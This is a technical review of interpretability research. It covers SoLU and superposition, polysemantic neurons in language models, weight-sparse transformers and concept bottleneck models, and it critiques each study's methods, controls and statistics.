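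The remaining two studies examine SoLU's drawbacks. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) applied a method called stitching to SoLU and GeLU models of three and four layers. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and trained only a linear connection between the two. If the early layers supply the information the later ones use, the combined model should predict text well.

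Brown and colleagues found that feeding a SoLU model's early layers into a GeLU model gave worse predictions than the reverse at every layer they tried. They conjecture that SoLU reduces how much a model's hidden layers can represent, a difference that ordinary performance tests did not reveal. Their control experiments allow another explanation. Joining a SoLU model to itself worked better than joining a GeLU model to itself, though a perfect connection would not reduce performance in either case. The later layers of a SoLU model may therefore be less affected by an imperfect connection, which would also make the GeLU-into-SoLU combination perform better. Brown and colleagues caution that their models had at most 13 million parameters and that the result might not hold for much larger ones.

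Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, added SoLU and a LayerNorm to small image classifiers. Accuracy fell by nearly 50% in networks built from the blocks of MobileNetV2 and V3, which were designed for phones, but by only about 1% in one based on the more recent ConvNeXt. In MobileNeXt, accuracy fell by 42% with the usual normalisation and by 4% after they replaced it with LayerNorm. They infer that the designs that lost the most accuracy depend on interference between features, which SoLU suppresses.

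These results show that SoLU with a LayerNorm can lower accuracy in some networks. They are weaker evidence about superposition. Hollard and colleagues added SoLU as an extra step at the end of each block, whereas Elhage and colleagues used it to replace an existing activation function, and an extra step can harm a network for many reasons. Hollard and colleagues also included the LayerNorm, which Elhage and colleagues say lets superposition return, so the lost accuracy can't be attributed to removing superposition.

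## Whether removing superposition makes neurons interpretable

SoLU discourages superposition but does not rule it out, so its results cannot show how interpretable neurons would be in a network without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which superposition was impossible and found that single neurons could still respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. Superposition and polysemanticity can each occur without the other, although people often treat them as one problem.

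### How the two come apart

Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. It is a hypothesis about how a whole layer represents its features, whereas polysemanticity is something observed in a single neuron.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents only two features, legal text and cooking. It might represent legal text with the activations (1, 1) and cooking with (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both topics and looks polysemantic, but there is no superposition, because the layer has as many neurons as features. The two directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. A later layer can detect legal text by adding the two activations and cooking by subtracting the second from the first.

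Some computations also call for neurons that mix quantities. A network can multiply x by y using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, with one neuron for each square. Both neurons then respond to both x and y, even though there are enough neurons for each quantity to have its own.

Neurons can also be interpretable despite superposition. For example, two neurons could represent three colours, with red as (1, 0), orange as (0.7, 0.7) and yellow as (0, 1). There are more features than neurons, but each neuron responds only to neighbouring colours, so both are easy to describe. Orange could also be considered a mixture of red and yellow rather than a separate feature. Whether a layer has superposition therefore depends partly on what counts as a feature.

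Bricken and colleagues found something similar in a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features in a much longer list. The features formed clusters of similar ones, including more than a hundred for the word "the" in different contexts. The researchers conjecture that the model stores the members of a cluster in especially tight superposition. A neuron shared only by features in one such cluster could still make sense to a reader. But neurons in the same model also responded to mixtures of inputs as different as Korean text and academic citations.

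### Models with one active neuron at a time

Bricken and colleagues expected a model without superposition to predict text less well, but they still wanted one for research because its neurons should have been easy to study. They tried several times to train models with sparse activations, and in the most extreme cases only one neuron in the layer could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because a feature cannot be a combination of neurons if no two are ever active together, but it did not produce "cleanly-interpretable neurons". The result shows that polysemantic neurons can survive without superposition. Their discussion gives no scores for these models, so it does not show how common such neurons were.

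They explain the result with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. The data contain four features, A, B, C and D, which are equally common and never occur together. Each feature is always followed by its own token, which the model has to predict from the neuron alone. The loss is cross-entropy, as in ordinary language models.

If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when the neuron is on, and the loss is zero. The neuron is off three quarters of the time, and the model then spreads its prediction evenly over three tokens, for a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. The average loss is therefore (3/4)·ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires on A or B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives better predictions than the monosemantic one.

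A general rule explains why. Let F be the feature that is present and N the state of the neuron. The lowest possible loss is the uncertainty about F that remains once N is known, H(F | N). Mutual information is the same in both directions, so H(F) − H(F | N) = H(N) − H(N | F). The feature fully determines whether the neuron fires, which makes H(N | F) zero. Hence

loss = H(F | N) = H(F) − H(N).

The data fix H(F), so training can lower the loss only by raising H(N). If the neuron fires a fraction q of the time, H(N) = −q·ln q − (1 − q)·ln(1 − q), which is largest when q is one half. The loss is therefore lowest for the neuron whose features have a combined frequency as close to one half as possible.

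This rule does not depend on what the features mean, so a neuron that fires on A or B is just as good as one that fires on A or C. A neuron that fires only on A is also just as good as one that fires on everything except A, because both give a reader of the neuron the same information.

The advantage of the polysemantic neuron depends on how common the features are. Suppose A has probability 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each. The table compares the two cases and also gives the loss under squared error, an alternative to cross-entropy.

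| The neuron fires on | Cross-entropy, equal features | Cross-entropy, A at 0.7 | Squared error, equal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| A or B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| B, C or D | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

When one feature, A, dominates, a neuron that responds only to A gives a lower cross-entropy loss than one that responds to A or B (0.33 against 0.44). If the other three features are equally likely, responding only to A is better whenever A's probability is above 0.4. So cross-entropy does not always reward polysemantic neurons. But most features in language have probabilities far below 0.4, and a neuron would have to respond to many of them to fire half the time.

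A real layer has many neurons, but the same reasoning applies if only one can be active at a time. N then stands for which neuron is on, and H(N) is largest when all the neurons are on equally often. With eight equally common features and four neurons, the loss is (5/8)·ln 5 ≈ 1.01 if three neurons have one feature each and the fourth has the other five, and 0.69 if each neuron has two. With eight neurons, each feature can have its own, and the loss is zero. The polysemantic neurons in this example come from a shortage of neurons, which is also the usual explanation for superposition. Blocking superposition doesn't remove the shortage, and features can still share a neuron.

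### Whether architecture can solve the problem

Bricken and colleagues conclude from the experiments and the example that the architectural approach is fundamentally not viable, and that no change of architecture can make a language model fully monosemantic. The experiments show that removing superposition is not enough to make neurons monosemantic, but the wider conclusion depends on several further conditions.

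Whether training favours a polysemantic neuron depends on the loss, as they acknowledge. Under squared error, both neurons in the table's last column score 0.50, so training favours neither. For some probabilities, the two losses favour different neurons. If A has probability 0.35 and the others share the rest equally, cross-entropy is lower for a neuron that fires on A or B (0.68 against 0.71), while squared error is lower for one that fires on A alone (0.43 against 0.48). Language models are trained on cross-entropy, so the squared-error results don't help their designers. Sparse autoencoders are trained on squared error, which is part of the case for using them.

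The example also assumes that each feature predicts a different token. Suppose instead that the four features are the words "Dr", "Professor", "three" and "four". The titles are followed by "Smith" or "Jones" with equal probability, and the numbers by "apples" or "pears". A neuron that fires on both titles lowers the loss to 0.69, while one that fires on "Dr" and "three" leaves it at 1.39, the same as with no neuron. When related features lead to similar predictions, training therefore favours neurons that group related features. A reader would call the neuron for titles broad rather than polysemantic. In language, some features lead to similar predictions and others don't, so the shortage of neurons could produce either broad or polysemantic neurons.

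The argument also applies only to full monosemanticity. A layer with 10% polysemantic neurons is not fully monosemantic, but it would be a great improvement on one with 90%, and the argument sets no limit on how far a design could reduce the share. It also concerns only the sparsity of activations, rather than connections. Gao and others showed in 2025 that training a transformer with few connections can make its circuits easier to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that sparsity in an architecture is valuable for interpretability.

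Some earlier evidence had made changes to training look more promising. Bricken and colleagues describe a study in which Jermyn and others trained small networks to recover sparse features from a compressed signal. The networks could reach the same loss with strongly monosemantic or polysemantic neurons, which suggested that designers could steer training toward the monosemantic solution without increasing the loss. Further work on more realistic tasks suggested that the equal losses were specific to the original task.

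Bricken and colleagues also compare SoLU with Mahinpei and colleagues' results on concept-based models. In both cases, trying to make each unit represent one thing left some other features more entangled. Bricken and colleagues expect this whenever a network has more features to represent than units, because limiting every unit to one feature would mean discarding the rest. Their negative verdict is somewhat more credible because it counts against their own laboratory's earlier approach, but they also use it to argue for the sparse autoencoder that their paper presents.

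### How readable ordinary neurons are

A design like SoLU makes sense only if ordinary neurons are hard to read. Evidence from 2023 suggested they were. Bricken and colleagues had a co-author, Adam Jermyn, score neurons and autoencoder features without knowing which were which. They drew examples from 11 equal bands across each unit's range of activation to avoid relying on the strongest activations. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that Jermyn could not form even a hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12.

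Cammarata describes a very different starting point, estimating from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% had no explanation yet. These percentages count each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", which raises the share with one job. A neuron with one job at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole counts as two clean poles, although someone counting whole neurons might call it polysemantic.

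The essay attributes most of what still looks polysemantic to a pattern Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to neighbouring cases step by step during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

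Cammarata's evidence on architecture comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues had described polysemantic neurons. They had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as all kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. This matches the example with titles and numbers, where a shortage of neurons leads to coarse categories.

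If this holds up, the original network's late layers were hard to read because of flaws in its design, and a change of architecture can make neurons readable even when that isn't the goal. Cammarata explicitly rejects superposition as the cause. But a classifier's last layer is an easy case. InceptionV1 sorts images into 1,000 classes and has 1,024 units in its last layer, so nearly every class could have its own unit. A language model doesn't choose from such a short list of answers. The result does not refute Bricken and colleagues, then, because their argument applies where features outnumber neurons.

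The essay calls itself a working hypothesis, and other researchers have objected to it. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the hypothesis little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% do not strictly contradict each other, because someone could label every neuron in a model correctly and still not know how the neurons work together.

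### What the 2026 studies measured

Four other studies from 2026 bear on the question, but each measured something different, and none of them simply repeated Cammarata's count.

Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its feedforward layers are divided into many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This shows that the model depends mainly on its strongest activations, but each of those could still have several meanings.

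To study meaning, they traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later parts of the model used its output. They grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" by the neuron's role, and found that most neurons had one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. They treat the similarity of the texts that activate a neuron as secondary, so a neuron that responds to varied texts but does the same thing in all of them can have a single mode. This is a reasonable way to describe computation, but more lenient than the 2023 test, which checked whether one description fitted the texts.

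They also tested written descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron, and a description that listed three unrelated topics could also pass. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

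These results concern strong activations, which the researchers define as roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's values and say account for most of its influence. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, report that a neuron's very highest activations account for only a small part of its causal effect, and that weaker activations often come from very different inputs. Both findings could be right, because that group includes far more than the very highest activations. In a sample of a billion tokens, the top 3% would be 30 million, while a person judging a neuron usually reads a few dozen of the strongest examples.

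Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, examined a neuron's output instead of the inputs that activate it. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running total. Unrelated texts can only change how much of that vector the neuron adds or subtracts, which is why Shone and Dunlap so rarely found two unrelated concepts in a neuron's contribution. They also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Their measure is useful for predicting how a neuron will affect the model's answer, but less useful for learning what the model has detected when the neuron becomes active.

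Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons it takes to explain a behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers" and measured how strongly it preferred the correct verb form, "like", over "likes". They kept a small set of neurons and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. A set is faithful if the model's preference remains after this, and complete if the preference disappears when they replace only that set's activations. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both measures. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better for the same number of units.

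Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than autoencoders, partly because they used the output of the whole feedforward layer instead of the activations inside it. Using those activations made the sets of units about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap.

Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons that were important for answering a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing a single neuron made the model answer most of 50 similar questions with the state instead of its capital. These interventions are strong evidence that the chosen neurons do what their descriptions suggest on this task. They don't show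 that the same neurons do nothing else in other texts, and 23 hand-picked neurons are weak evidence about the other 234. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

In a reply to Tigges and colleagues, inneratom-ai measured the same kind of sparsity in 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needs about 14,000 neurons per token, and the largest, which has 36 times as many neurons in total, needs about 286,000. The number needed rose about sixfold in Qwen3, 2.3-fold in OLMo and 1.4-fold in Granite. Whether larger models seem easier to interpret therefore depends on whether one measures the share of neurons or the number.

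The same study found that the original figure depended on which components were included. Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but had left a shared expert that is always on untouched. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. A rule that ranks all the neurons together achieves the same loss by keeping 12%.

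In mixture-of-experts models, the router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert receives only certain tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, neurons in two such models looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai did not test the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

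The evidence in the reply doesn't fully support its title, *LLMs are not already clean*. The reply measures how many neurons are needed, not how many functions each one has, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 90% estimate. The writers plan to test the estimate in a separate study by labeling neurons.

The choice of texts could change any of these results. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that people want to understand models mainly to anticipate their behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and proposes testing neurons on gibberish, on invented patterns the model must learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. A neuron with one clear role in ordinary text might respond differently to these. The model's age also matters. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*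 reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable than those based on the main directions in which the activations vary. This agrees with Cammarata's view that older networks are harder to interpret, but does not show that superposition or any other single cause is responsible.

The studies make it likely that neurons in recent language models are more readable than most researchers believed in 2023. It is unclear how much of the difference from earlier results comes from the models, because the methods also changed. The median score of 0 came from testing the full range of activations in a model with 512 neurons. The 90% figure comes from a far larger model and depends heavily on how far down that range one looks.

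### What this means for the gain from a special design

An interpretability gain is measured against an ordinary model, so it shrinks if the ordinary model becomes more interpretable. Suppose a new design had made 60% of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer readable. That would have looked like a breakthrough over the original network, where almost none were readable, but it is far fewer than in Cammarata's updated version, whose updates were not meant to help interpretability.

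The same could apply to SoLU, whose neurons passed a quick reading test about 60% of the time in models of up to 40 layers, compared with 35% for neurons in ordinary models. SoLU therefore reduced the share of neurons that failed from 65% to 40%, a cut of nearly two fifths. If only 10% of an ordinary model's neurons failed the same test, an equal cut would leave 6% failing, a gain of 4 percentage points instead of 25. That gain would be hard to detect, because with 60 neurons from each model, as in the original test, its standard error would be about 5 points. Making the gain twice its standard error would take about 370 neurons from each model.

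The 60% and 90% figures come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't show that SoLU makes neurons worse. A fair comparison would train a SoLU model and a current ordinary model of the same size on the same data and score both by the same method. It would also need to separate the effect of the design from improvements that any recent model would have. Arora and colleagues suggest that standard architectures have been moving toward sparser activations anyway, through gated neurons and mixtures of experts.

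They ask for a similar comparison in research on sparse autoencoders, arguing that anyone who proposes a new method should report how well ordinary neurons do on the same task, because otherwise nobody knows how much the method adds. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides such a baseline for two practical uses. Ordinary neurons, selected without any extra training, usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than a keyword search. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Researchers could run the same tests on designs that are claimed to make neurons more readable, and the results would not depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as one concept.

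Special designs could still be useful even with a better baseline. In a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, the 2–4% that Cammarata cannot yet explain would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. Someone auditing the model for hidden behaviour might care more about those than about all the rest. A random sample of 60 neurons would contain only a few of them, so researchers testing whether a design makes them readable would have to look for them specifically.

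## How designers' own demonstrations can overstate the gain

A demonstration overstates a design's gain when the gain is smaller on tasks, data and measures that the designers did not choose. If a new kind of bottleneck cuts leakage by 70% in its designers' experiments but by 20% in other people's, the first figure overstates the gain by 50 percentage points, even if every figure in the original paper is correct. This can happen without dishonesty, because designers know which tasks suit their method and have good reason to keep adjusting it until it does well on the tests they picked.

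Weight-sparse transformers are a useful case because outside researchers began testing them within months. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, leaving each neuron with so few connections that a person might be able to trace them all.

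### Circuit size as a stand-in for understanding

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks for their models, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes (single neurons or channels) that could still do the task with every other node fixed at its average activation. They measured the size of this circuit by counting its edges, the nonzero weights between its nodes. At the same task error, a sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well.

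They note that size is only a proxy for interpretability. A small circuit is easier to read, but it explains the model only if the full model works the same way. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, examined both circuit size and this match with the full model, using new models trained on simple stories. Counting nodes instead of edges, Drori again found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two tasks, both about matching a pronoun to a name. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller. The result on size therefore mostly held with different tasks, different data and a different measure of size.

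The circuits were less convincing as explanations. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. There was no reason for the model to have learned this task, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes.

In another test, Drori searched for circuits using only sentences about two people of opposite genders, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". A circuit can predict the pronoun in these sentences by matching the gender of the first name or by picking the opposite of the second. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Yet many of the 77 circuits that met the target on the original sentences gave the correct pronoun almost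 no probability when both people had the same gender.

Part of the problem comes from LayerNorm, as it did with SoLU. Removing most of the nodes shrinks the activations, and LayerNorm scales up whatever is left, so a few weak contributions can determine the output. When Drori fixed the LayerNorm scale at its value in the full model, the circuits needed many more nodes.

Drori's criticism may not fully apply to the original circuits. Drori set the unwanted nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this gave smaller circuits, and later acknowledged that averages might have given more faithful ones. Gao and colleagues had also checked that removing a circuit's nodes from the full model badly hurt its performance on the task. This shows the nodes matter, but not that they play the same role in the full model as in the circuit. Drori found several that did not. Drori blames the search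 method and does not take the results as evidence against sparse training.

### Examples chosen for their simplicity

Gao and colleagues explained three of their circuits by hand, "chosen for their apparent simplicity", and spent about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string. A reader who sees a circuit this simple may expect the rest of the model to be as easy to understand.

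Weights drawn at random give a better idea of the rest of a model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, randomly sampled nonzero weights from the feedforward layers of four models. They set each weight to zero, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write short rules describing those places, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule covered no more than half the text.

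The table shows the percentage of weights whose best rule passed, first on the text used to write the rule and then on new text. For the last column, the average score over ten further samples had to pass clearly.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, from Drori | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
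| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Fifteen per cent is far less than the three diagrams might suggest, but it is strong evidence that the design improves on dense models. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero. Out of every 1,000 weights, roughly 18 in the sparse model are nonzero and have no passing rule, compared with about 985 in the dense model.

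The test may also miss some readable weights, because its rules could refer only to nearby words. A weight that mattered "inside an unfinished string" would fail. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### Model sizes and judges

A gain can depend on model size, and designers often test a narrow range of sizes. SoLU's gain was smaller in the 64-layer model, so it would have looked larger if the tests had stopped at 40 layers. Gao and colleagues found that wider sparse models offered a better trade-off between prediction and circuit size. But they could not yet go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

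Critics can also generalize wrongly from a single model. Fixing the LayerNorm's scale produced circuits that handled same-gender sentences better in one of Drori's models, which was 3,072 units wide, but worse in another, which was 1,024 units wide. Someone who had tested only one of them would have wrongly concluded that the remedy generally helps or generally hurts, though Drori warns that luck in tuning the search might explain the difference.

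Designers often also judge whether their own models are readable. Blinding helps, but the researchers who rated SoLU neurons blind still decided what counted as a pass. Automated judging also involves choices that can change the results. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried four language models as rule writers, the share of weights that passed shifted by up to about 30 percentage points, although the four models being tested stayed in the same order.

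A successful prediction depends less on anyone's judgment. Gao and colleagues concluded that one circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. If so, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close the list wrongly. The full model failed this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is the paper's best evidence that the designers understood something about the full model, not just the extracted circuit.

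### Missing controls

The simplest way to get a sparse network is to prune a trained one by deleting its least important weights. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned 70% or 90% of the weights in image classifiers. Pruned networks usually need further training to recover their accuracy, and this training can itself change how interpretable a network looks, so Zhang gave an unpruned copy the same further training.

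Pruning made the weights more modular, meaning that they divided more cleanly into groups with few connections between them. Their modularity score rose from 0.27 to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and to 1.03 at 90%. The circuits for recognising each class ended up with fewer weights but not fewer nodes. They had about a third as many weights at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%. The average circuit took up 15.0% of the nodes in the original model, and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the pruned models.

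They contained fewer weights only because the whole network did. Further training alone changed the scores for single neurons and saliency maps about as much as pruning did, so without that control, those changes would have looked like effects of pruning.

The number of edges is therefore a risky measure for any sparse model, including those of Gao and colleagues, because even a randomly chosen set of nodes has fewer edges when most weights are zero. Zhang's result doesn't refute theirs, because a model trained to be sparse from the start can be organised differently from one pruned afterward. Drori's node counts, which were also lower on two tasks, support the claim by Gao and colleagues better than the factor of 16 does.

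An untrained network is a more basic control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found "active" regions because it tested many points without correcting for false positives. *Dead Salmons* reports a similar result for BERT, an early language model, with all its weights set at random. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a probe could partly predict the sentiment from them.

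A correction for the number of tests removes those correlations. In harder cases, a trained network beats chance by a wide margin, but so does a random one, because it still passes on information about the words it receives. The paper recommends running the whole analysis on randomised copies and reporting how far the trained network exceeds them. Twenty copies are enough for a test at the usual 5% level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

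Such controls suit interpretable designs well. Mahinpei and colleagues' 100 random concepts were one such control for CBMs, because they supported 92% accuracy while explaining nothing. For SoLU, someone could count how many neurons in an untrained model pass the two-minute test. Any that passed would do so because of the activation function and the evaluators' readiness to see patterns, not because of anything the network had learned.

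### Explanations that depend on the dataset

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT's last layer. On one dataset, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meanings of song titles. The strongest examples among 58,645 sentences from a Wikipedia-based question-answering dataset had nothing to do with song titles, and those from a collection of books suggested a third meaning. Each explanation looked convincing to someone who had seen only one dataset. The neurons Bolukbasi and colleagues studied showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets, according to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023).

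Some explanations of neurons are still useful despite the illusion. According to the survey, some directions in BERT's activations kept their meaning across datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that make one particular next word more likely should behave more consistently. The strongest examples for the neurons in that study also came from at least two parts of the Pile, a dataset that mixes many kinds of text. Such a mixture makes a false explanation less likely, but the paper acknowledges that the illusion could return if all of a neuron's strongest examples came from one kind of text.

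A demonstration of a CBM can benefit from a favourable list of concepts as well as from favourable images. Koh and colleagues used species-level labels for their birds, and Havasi and colleagues tested their hard CBMs mainly with complete concept sets. The CBM-Bench results cover other lists.

### CBM-Bench

Alshami and colleagues trained six supervised CBMs, which learn from annotated concepts, on the same kind of network and averaged three runs of each. The six included two versions of the stochastic CBM, a hard design that models which concepts tend to occur together, along with designs already described. They used the bird photographs, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. Pascal-Part has 4,737 photographs of single objects in 20 classes, with 89 parts as concepts. A standard network was right 89% of the time on Pascal-Part.

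The table gives accuracy on Pascal-Part and the results of two tests on bird images. In the first bird test, the researchers gave the models artificial images in which one attribute had replaced another. The columns show how often the models detected the new attribute and how often they correctly rejected the old one. In the second, the researchers deleted concepts from the bottleneck, starting with the most important. The deletion score is the average accuracy as concepts are deleted, so a low score means the model's answers depend on a few concepts.

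| Model | Pascal-Part accuracy | New attribute detected | Old attribute rejected | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 80% | 28% | 61% | 0.10 |
| CEM | 81% | 33% | 52% | 0.47 |
| Minimal CBM | 83% | 33% | 59% | 0.11 |
| Autoregressive (hard) | 58% | 34% | 50% | 0.09 |
| Stochastic, per image (hard) | 70% | 34% | 52% | 0.07 |
| Stochastic, shared (hard) | 52% | 31% | 51% | 0.07 |

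As claimed, hard CBMs leaked very little on all three datasets. The claim that they need not lose much accuracy held only on birds, where the autoregressive model was right 72% of the time and the plain CBM 70%. On Pascal-Part, the autoregressive model was 22 percentage points less accurate than the plain CBM. Plain CBMs stayed within three points of a standard network on birds, but the gap was six points on PartImageNet and nine on Pascal-Part. CEMs were more accurate than plain CBMs on every dataset, as their designers had found, but their high deletion score indicates that the answer stays the same even when many concepts are removed.

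Despite their high concept accuracy, none of the models detected the new attribute in the edited birds much more than a third of the time, which Alshami and colleagues say is below chance. They suspect the models had memorised which attributes go with each species.

They also measured how much of a concept's saliency map fell on the right part. With Grad-CAM, a common saliency method, the share was 11–17% on PartImageNet and 6–7% on Pascal-Part. Given the part sizes they list, a map spread evenly over the whole image would score about 7% and 5% respectively, so the Pascal-Part maps were barely better than no localisation. The ranking of the models is much less certain, because on birds the minimal CBM came last with two saliency methods and tied for first with a third.

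They combined leakage, poor localisation and low purity into an "intervention risk", though they did not combine everything into one overall ranking. Purity is how exclusively each predicted concept matches one annotated concept. Hard CBMs had the lowest risk. This risk score is another proxy, since the paper compares it with accuracy, not with the results of someone correcting the concepts. Purity may also favour hard models by construction, because it falls when a concept's score varies among images with the same annotation, even if the variation only reflects warranted uncertainty.

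The benchmark also covers five unsupervised CBMs, which discover their own concepts. Their designers had reported that most of these concepts have a single meaning. An existing measure, based on a model's descriptions of the image regions that activate a concept, contradicted this, and two of the CBMs, CFM and MSAE, scored among the worst on it. Alshami and colleagues attributed the conflict to flaws in that measure and introduced their own, which checks whether the regions form visually distinct clusters, and CFM and MSAE scored best on it.

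Three of the five models, including CFM, have a designer among the benchmark's authors. For that part of the benchmark, the authors therefore chose a measure partly because it agreed with claims some of them had made. But they also checked the measure against the judgments of 45 people, who assessed whether highlighted image regions showed the same thing, for 60 concepts in all. The new measure correlated with these judgments at 0.51 and the old one at 0.18.

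The check favours the new measure, but the reported p-values raise doubts. Across 60 concepts, a correlation of 0.18 would have a p-value of about 0.18 rather than the reported 0.002, so the two correlations probably rest on different numbers of ratings. The new measure also uses only the 15 images that activate a concept most, and the same weakness led SoLU's designers to lose confidence in their own measure. By the new measure, with a low threshold for counting clusters as separate, 33% of CFM's concepts and 65% of the worst model's still had several meanings on photographs of everyday scenes.

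Those 45 people judged concepts but did not use a model to make decisions. The email and sparrow studies by Bogani and colleagues came closer to real use and found a benefit only under certain conditions. Neither study involved experts such as the radiologists Koh and colleagues had in mind.

### A model trained on its own test

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* introduced the f-CBM, which handles images and text together, in March 2026. Its training penalises the square of the CTL leakage score, and it replaces the linear label predictor with one that can learn a curve for each concept. The designers compared it with three other CBMs on accuracy, concept error, CTL and ICL. Because training minimised CTL directly, a low CTL shows that the penalty worked, but it is weak evidence that less information leaks.

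The difference matters because CTL is a net quantity. The leakage penalty is smallest when a predicted concept carries exactly as much information about the answer as its annotation does, even if the information is different. A predictor that leaks as much information as it loses, like the one in the earlier example of four bird species, would therefore incur no leakage penalty, although the concept loss still discourages errors in predicting the concept.

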